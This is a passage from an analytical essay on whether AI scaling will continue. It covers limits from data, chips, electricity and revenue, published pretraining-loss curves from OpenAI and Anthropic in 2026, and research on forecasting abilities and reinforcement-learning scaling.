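Latency limits scaling because each training step has to wait for the one before it. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text helps less.

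Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a figure of about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is within the first estimate's margin of error, on computing clusters that would cost more than $100 billion.

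These estimates describe what companies could do if they chose to pay for it, and they allow for somewhat slower growth. 80,000 Hours expects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to be possible by about 2028. Reaching 10²⁹ two years later would require growth of only 2.2-fold a year, compared with the historical fourfold.

### Text and its substitutes

The 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter shows how much text such a run would need. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, so

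C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times what Chinchilla was trained on. Compute grows with the square of the number of training tokens, so ten times the compute needs only about three times the text.

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, or roughly 670 trillion tokens, and expects it to grow by half by 2030. That would be enough for scaling to continue only if developers could use nearly all of it, including the spam. Forecasts of when text will run out therefore depend heavily on the quality required. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) repeats a prediction that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI counted public human text more broadly and estimated that developers would use it up between 2026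 and 2032.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a text are almost as good as new text, and that further passes are worth less and less. With four passes, the 820 trillion tokens would require only about 205 trillion different ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compared their 2023 formula, which discounts repeated text, with the 2022 formula on nine sets of training runs, holding back the runs with the most data as a test. The 2023 formula predicted the held-back runs better in seven sets, equally well in one and worse in one.

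Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could roughly triple the supply of training data, but copyright law may reduce it. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, points to a recent US appeals court decision that training on copyrighted material is not fair use. The ruling fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that companies would never strictly run out of data but would pay more and more for it.

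Model-generated data could matter more than any of these, because developers can train the next model on the correct solutions that RL yields. Benjamin Todd thinks this "largely solves" the data bottleneck, and Genewein and colleagues think self-generated experience may get around it fairly smoothly. Since RL already uses most training compute, a company can spend more on training without finding more text.

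This answer is a better defense of the claim that AI will keep progressing than of the pretraining law. A million checked proofs don't replace a million books as a source of general knowledge. Todd offers some evidence that the benefits extend more widely, such as o1 improving at legal reasoning apparently without being trained on it, but that is a single example reported by a podcaster. RL compute also can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, because it is now the largest part of training compute and can grow only about as fast as the total.

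### Chips and electricity

AI companies have been able to buy more chips each year partly by taking capacity from other customers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes all the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced production to mobile phones. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take up about half of it. One more doubling would use all of it, and further growth would depend on how fast TSMC could build new factories.

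Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd reports an estimate that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the available computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

Chip sales show no sign of the limit yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute could grow faster than the world total for a while if they took a larger share, but this would be a one-time gain of at most three- to fivefold.

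Epoch AI's electricity calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But by 2030 chips should be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic should double that efficiency, and the run can last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Large aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-intensive plants, need about one gigawatt.

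The US generates 477 gigawatts on average, so it can supply the 6 needed for one training run, but it may not be able to do so in one place or within a few years. The AI industry as a whole needs far more. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40%. Todd thinks that is possible, but building the power plants would take time, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the current price.

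One early forecast shows the risk of treating such limits as firmer than they are. In *what game over for the latest paradigm*, Marcus cited a draft paper he was contributing to, which estimated that mastering the BIG-bench benchmark by scaling would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. That is about 20,000 times what 27 megawatts would supply over the 72 days that Llama 3.1 took to train. Models have since improved steadily on the hardest part of the benchmark, and no training run has used anywhere near that much electricity.

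### Revenue and the cost of training

Training runs are still affordable. Dario Amodei has projected that models of the size expected around 2028 will cost about $10 billion to train, and Marcus cites a report that Anthropic had already spent that much developing its Claude 5.5 family. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion a year. That revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

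But training the final model is only part of the cost. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Marcus argues that this spending leaves little room for profit, especially since cheap Chinese models have started price wars. He also points to a report that OpenAI's revenue would be $20 billion lower than the company had projected.

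Both sides agree that revenue has to keep growing. If training compute grows fourfold a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, the largest run costs about 2.9 times more every year. Revenue that triples each year can cover this cost indefinitely. But if revenue growth drops to 50% a year when the largest run costs a tenth of revenue, the largest run would take about 70% of revenue after three years and more than all of it after four. The one-tenth starting point is generous, because the $100 billion is split among several companies and each must pay for its own runs.

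Todd estimates that training runs a hundred times larger than those possible in 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. He compares this to the building of the railways and thinks AI revenue could reach trillions within one to three years on current trends. Those trends would have to continue even as AI revenue became a noticeable share of the world economy.

### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from spending more. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years, while the computation a dollar buys is growing about 1.4-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, better value for money accounts for only about a quarter of the growth. The table shows how much compute would increase at several rates over the three years from the end of 2026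 to the start of 2030.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Past growth of training runs | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 3-fold | Current growth of all AI compute | 27 times | 59,000 times |
| 2.5-fold | Current growth in new AI chips | 16 times | 9,500 times |
| 1.5-fold | Growth limited by chip factories | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| 1.4-fold | Constant spending on better hardware | 2.7 times | 29 times |

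At current rates, training compute can grow by another 1.2 to 1.8 orders of magnitude before 2030. If spending then stopped growing and only the hardware improved, compute would grow by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a decade, an increase that takes less than two and a half years at the old rate of fourfold a year. Under the 2022 formula, this growth would still cut the reducible loss by about 40%. Progress would seem to have stopped to anyone used to the early 2020s, even though the scaling law still held.

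Better algorithms would partly offset slower growth in compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while compute grew by only 50%, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and progress that now takes two years would take a little over three. Todd estimates three to five years. He expects five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows sharply, since each discovery tends to be harder than the last and researchers need compute for their experiments.

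Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A very expensive AGI built just before the slowdown would therefore soon become much cheaper to run.

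None of these limits would make the scaling law fail. Chips, power and money determine how far along the curve companies can go, and Ord's argument assumes that the curve is right. A shortage of text would make the loss level off, as the 2022 formula predicts. Hooker's suggestion that the current architecture is saturated does challenge the law, but her talk gave no measurements of loss to support it. These arguments therefore mainly support the claim that companies will soon be unable to afford further scaling. Enough revenue could pay for more factories and power stations, but it could not make scaling work if the law failed.

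### AGI by around 2030, or slower progress

Because of these limits, Todd expects either AGI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown. Compute and the research workforce are growing unusually fast, and neither can keep up this pace much beyond 2030. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the number of people who could do this work is limited. If a discovery is most likely when the effort devoted to it is growing fastest, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year should be highest before about 2030 and lower afterwards.

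He says growth could continue if AI earned enough to pay for its own expansion, or became good enough at research to replace the scientists whom companies can no longer find. Either would have to happen before growth slows, which he expects between 2028 and 2032. Very roughly, he gives a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to this happening somewhat later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades of more ordinary progress. His estimates can easily shift by 25 percentage points from day to day.

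A slowdown would not necessarily rule out AGI, because compute would keep growing. At 50% a year, it would still increase almost sixtyfold in a decade. If AGI needs only ten times the compute of the models of 2030, reaching it would take about six years at that rate, compared with less than two at the earlier rate of fourfold a year. If it needs 10,000 times as much, it would take about 23 years instead of seven, unless better algorithms make up the difference. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and we can't work it out from the physical limits on chips and power.

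## Whether the pretraining law still holds at the frontier

The supply of chips and power limits how large a training run can be. Only a few companies can check whether a run of that size reaches the loss that the law predicts. They keep the size and compute of their leading models secret, so for years outsiders had to rely on leaks, hints and one unusually open report. Outsiders got better evidence in November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published the losses of their successive base models.

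### GPT-4 and a forecast made in advance

The open report was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023. Shortly after the training run began, the company fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that it had trained in the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4 finished very close to the prediction.

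OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It measured the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that pass a problem's tests, and averaged the logarithm of that rate across problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 would probably both fail a single attempt, but the logarithm captures the tenfold difference between them. On 23 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, the average improved smoothly with compute, and GPT-4's result was close to the forecast. The method worked almost as well on most other groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

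OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is still some of the best public evidence for the continuation claim, because it covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute and could easily have failed. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times the compute by which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down. But the forecast was for a single training run, and outsiders can't verify when OpenAI made it. The GPT-4 report also left out the model's size and compute, so nobody else could repeat the fit.

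### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of the companies' hopes. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that the pretraining paradigm "may be hitting a wall". In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025.

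The new models' loss might have been higher than the scaling law predicted, or it might have fallen as predicted while users and managers found the improvement too small to justify the cost. Press coverage discussed the models' quality but didn't report their losses, so readers couldn't tell which had happened.

Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that it was about five times bigger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said its loss had followed the scaling law. But OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and 15 times as much per output token. In April OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because the cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks. Developers lost access in July.

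GPT-4.5 therefore fits the second reading. The 2026 data confirm that its base model was a real improvement, but few customers wanted to pay for it when reinforcement learning was improving smaller models faster.

Google gave the opposite impression in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Google published no loss, compute or model size with this statement, so the improvement could have come from a larger run, better data or a better method. Vinyals is in a good position to know whether pretraining still produces gains, but he was also promoting a product.

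### What Mythos adds

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is the usual example of a larger pretraining run producing a better model, but outsiders mostly inferred the size of the run from how good the model was. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive. That research could have improved pretraining, RL, or something else.

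Late in 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gave a reason to doubt that pretraining explains a speedup in Anthropic's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but only OpenAI's models had sped up. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale RL, which Anthropic may have adopted later, wouldn't explain this second change.

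The timing makes this plausible, since Anthropic's acceleration started before Mythos came out. But a larger pretraining run could also have contributed. Benchmark scores can't separate the two causes because both raise them, so Mythos on its own is weak evidence for the law. Pretraining loss can separate them, since developers measure it on the base model before RL begins.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

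On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the missing record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki wants developers to track loss and use it in shared safety standards, and he says this outweighed the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

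The record covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. The table adds the number of equally likely tokens each value corresponds to.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
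|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.9 mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the two can't be compared.

Loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of the 2026 model GPT-5.5. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal OpenAI model had a lower loss still.

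This largely settles what the 2024 reports meant for OpenAI. Those who sensed a slowdown were right that the company's ordinary base models had stopped getting better at prediction. For instance, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss. The models' capabilities kept growing because of post-training. But the one much larger model of those years had a lower loss, so the stall is poor evidence that the law had failed.

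### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines to the remaining data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

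If the faster rate continued, base models would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 within about five or six months. At the earlier rate, this would take roughly three years. Forecasts of AGI therefore depend heavily on whether the faster rate lasts.

The first line makes the improvement look spread over more than three years, when nearly all of it came at the start. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09 by early 2026, depending on the date used for GPT-3.5, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Ordinary base models then stayed about level.

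In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods and its stock of chips kept growing. A model code-named Spud combined these improvements around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then train several larger models in quick succession, and gw estimates that the five or six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 leave enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat", and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

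A rough calculation supports gw. Under the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. Suppose the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.4 and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as 80,000 Hours estimates. The loss should then fall from 0.91 for one base model to about 0.75 for its successor a year later, a drop of 0.16. With an irreducible loss of 0.6, the drop would be 0.10. Both irreducible losses are guesses, and the exponent for this code may differ, but the fall of 0.156 a year in 2026 is close to what ordinary scaling would give. The flat years before 2026 still need explaining. OpenAI may have kept its base models small so that they were cheap to run, and spent the extra compute on RL.

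Once the company has caught up by using its spare chips and accumulated methods, further progress depends on how fast it adds chips and develops new methods, so the loss should fall more slowly than it did in 2026.

Another possible cause is that AI has started to speed up AI research, in which case the fast rate might last or even increase. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The date suggests he doesn't think the burst has already happened. OpenAI is vaguer about what produced *GPT-6 Astra*, crediting years of research and "big bets" on pretraining, RL and alignment.

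The bend might also come partly from the measurements. Toby Ord worries that it does. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, an equally good model's total loss is spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises by about 3%, or 0.03. That increase is larger than a year's progress at the earlier rate. The tokenizer change could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

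Another objection is that the test uses code. If OpenAI put more code in its recent training data, its models would get better at predicting code without necessarily getting better at anything else. Ord has made this objection too. Ivanov tested whether it matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 models with public weights and between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data. The three results correlated strongly, meaning that models that predict code well usually predict other text well too.

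Ivanov's finding makes it less likely that the code test is badly misleading, but it doesn't rule out a problem at OpenAI. He used no OpenAI models and none of OpenAI's own code. Even with a strong correlation across 19 models, one company's models could still improve more on code than on prose.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although he sees drawbacks in basing safety limits on it.

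Loss falls over time at both companies. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves can't show whose base models are better at a given date, and equal falls in loss don't necessarily mean equal improvement.

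Comparing their shapes is still useful. If the law had broken down for everyone in 2023, Anthropic's progress should have stalled too. Its progress was steadier, which suggests that OpenAI's flat years came from OpenAI's own choices or problems. That again fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up in 2026.

Kaplan writes that large-scale RL greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed loss. If Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, late-arriving RL can't fully explain Mythos's jump in capabilities, and pretraining must have improved as well. How much each contributed is still unknown.

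METR's researchers were puzzled that neither the ECI nor METR's own capabilities index changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. In a note of 5 December, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improvement in this skill could have raised scores while the loss was flat. If that improvement then slowed, it could have hidden some of the benefit when the loss began to fall. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

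### Loss against date, or loss against compute

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, took OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining isn't levelling off. But in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he also says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so its data can't be used to test the scaling law directly.

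Later models usually use more compute than earlier ones, but they also have better data and better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and recipes. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare between models with different training data. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The experiments used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so these figures may not apply to leading models, but the results do show that base models can improve a lot without more compute.

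The irreducible loss in OpenAI's series is also unknown, so it is hard to estimate compute from loss. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take, at the 2022 rate of improvement, to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 times |
| 0.4 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 80 times |
| 0.65 | 300 times |

If the effective compute for pretraining had grown twelvefold a year for the three and a half years after GPT-4's release, it would have increased about 6,000-fold, far more than any figure in the table. One explanation is that OpenAI put much less of its growing compute into pretraining than this assumes, which is likely given the rise of RL and the cost of running large models. Another is that each increase in compute now yields less improvement than the 2022 formula predicts. Supporters and critics of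 the continuation claim can accept every number OpenAI released and still disagree about the explanation.

A direct test would need several things that neither company has published:

- the parameters, training tokens and compute of each base model;
- a series of models that share one recipe, data mix and tokenizer, so that better methods don't pass for the effect of scale;
- a prediction from small runs, with a margin of error, that the developer publishes before the large run ends;
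- held-out text of several kinds, all of it more recent than the training data.

The margin of error would have to be small, because if the reducible loss is 0.3, ten times the compute should lower the total loss by only about 0.09. Videau and colleagues found an error of 5% in the 2022 formula for their largest models. On a loss of 0.9, an error of that size would be 0.045, half the expected drop.

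OpenAI met part of this standard with GPT-4. It could repeat the exercise and let an outside auditor hold the prediction if it didn't want competitors to see the compute.

### What this means for the three views

The evidence goes most clearly against the critics who thought that pretraining itself had stopped working. OpenAI's loss fell further in 2026 than in the three years before, and Anthropic's never stalled in the same way. To maintain their view, these critics would have to argue that the 2026 improvement came only from better data and methods, not from more compute. That is hard to argue because GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, matched the loss of a 2026 model that had another year of research behind it.

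The curves don't show the cost of each reduction in loss, so they hardly affect the argument that developers will run short of data, chips or money. If reducing loss by 0.15 took 300 times the compute, another reduction of that size may be unaffordable.

The new evidence supports the view that the laws will continue to hold, but doesn't confirm it. The loss of leading base models is still falling, the published figures show no sign of a floor, and the one well-documented forecast came true. It is reasonable to think the law probably still holds in its general form. But nobody outside the companies can say whether the exponent is the same as in 2022, and better training data could easily hide a modest bend in the curve.

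Critics who think current architectures lack an ability needed for AGI can accept all of this, because new models can get better at predicting OpenAI's code every year without learning anything from their own work after release.

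## Whether more compute brings more ability

A falling loss matters to the forecast only if it lets models do more. For a base model, researchers can check directly whether scores on tasks rise as the loss falls. Leading models also go through reinforcement learning and use extra computation when they run, so their abilities also depend on how much they improve with more of each.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

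In 2022, Wei and colleagues documented abilities they called emergent. Smaller models did about as well as random guessing, but performance rose sharply beyond a certain model size. If this is common, AGI is hard to forecast, because a smooth loss curve doesn't show whether an important new ability will appear.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose models add numbers whose sum has 15 digits, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting a digit wrong. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets the whole sum right with probability p¹⁵.

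| Compute | Chance of getting a digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 | almost 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 9 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 80% | 12 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 14.3 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 14.6 | 68% |

On a test of 100 sums that gives no partial credit, the first two models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly around the fourth. Counting the same models' correct digits instead shows the biggest improvement at the start and smaller ones afterwards. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability avoided this problem by using logarithms, because the logarithm of p¹⁵ is 15 times the logarithm of p.

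This makes emergence less mysterious, but anyone who needs the sum still needs all 15 digits to be correct. The same goes for any long task in which small errors add up, so useful abilities can still appear over a fairly small range of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites two later studies in which scaling remained irregular despite carefully chosen metrics.

### Forecasting scores from loss

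Researchers often forecast a model's score in two steps, predicting its loss from its compute and then its score from its loss. The second step works best when the models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved at prediction, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

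The text on which researchers measure loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections of web text, using a question-answering test called CoQA. Models trained on one collection seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. OpenAI's published series uses loss on code, so two of its models with the same loss could differ in other abilities if their training data differed.

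Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models with a narrow range of losses, but did show one in a group with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. Their result is a good reason to distrust a forecast for any single task, but it doesn't show that ability stops improving, since improvement can be noisy or sudden.

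Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's task scores instead of looking for one formula. The network uses the model's scores from the first 20% of its training run, along with the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 pieces of text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual logistic formula, an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into a score.

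The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on four of the tasks. The first column of results is for a forecaster who always guesses earlier models' average score on the task.

| Task | Always guessing the average | Logistic formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
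| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the formula hardly beats guessing the average, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true loss at every point, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. About 90% of the network's advantage came from each model's earlier scores, and the rest came from the detailed text probabilities. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores didn't help.

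The network also worked for tasks and types of model that were not in its training data. But it can't forecast a model's performance before that model's training starts, and the tests covered only classification tasks and open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The network is more useful to a developer deciding whether to stop a disappointing training run than to someone predicting what a model a thousand times larger could do.

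Forecasts are more accurate for the best models than for typical ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 open models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after post-training. This score stayed fairly stable from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, but on hard mathematics it kept rising for the same amount of pretraining compute.

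Zhang and colleagues also found that base models are already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model knows but a poor one to how well it will reason after further training.

### RL curves that look straight and then flatten

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's results on AIME, a mathematics contest. The score rises with the compute used for RL in one chart and with test-time compute in the other. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, infers from the spacing on the axes that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and more test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

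Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that other companies had reported results on mathematics contests that were "log-linear" in training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. He concluded that RL scales in the same way as pretraining. In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, which was about 17 for o1.

A log-linear trend in scores has to end, however, because no score can exceed 100%. At 17 points per tenfold increase, a model that starts at 66% reaches 100% after two more tenfold increases. The trend may flatten much earlier.

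Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the first large study of how RL scales in language models. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on one AI chip). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the average pass rate. They fitted the results with

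R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, so by this estimate the model would solve at most about 61% of such problems per attempt, however long it trained.

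The formula shows why a straight line on a chart like OpenAI's is weak evidence about what comes next. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 61% and B is 1.

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.7% | |
| 1 | 40.5% | 16.8 points |
| 10 | 57.3% | 16.8 points |
| 100 | 60.6% | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 0.4 points |

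Someone who measured only the first three rows would see a perfect log-linear trend over a hundredfold increase in compute, but the next tenfold increase would bring only a fifth of the gain expected from that trend.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the second half. This was a much easier test than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, since it covered a doubling of compute instead of a 10,000-fold increase. They also measured performance on problems from the same set as the training problems, although scores on a separate AIME test rose as well.

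The ceiling matters for the claim that scaling will continue because, unlike the irreducible loss in pretraining, it depends on the recipe and the model as well as the problems. When the pass rate levels off at 61%, 39% of attempts still fail on problems that have correct answers. More compute on the same recipe won't fix those failures, so RL will keep improving models only if developers keep raising the ceiling.

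Developers can raise the ceiling in several ways. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Developers can use more compute to get longer outputs and larger models, but someone had to discover the arithmetic problem.

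Amodei's comparison with pretraining is therefore only partly right. RL is predictable over short ranges once a developer has a stable recipe. But no published formula yet combines pretraining compute, model size and RL compute the way the 2022 formula combines parameters and data. Khatri and colleagues list such a formula as future work.

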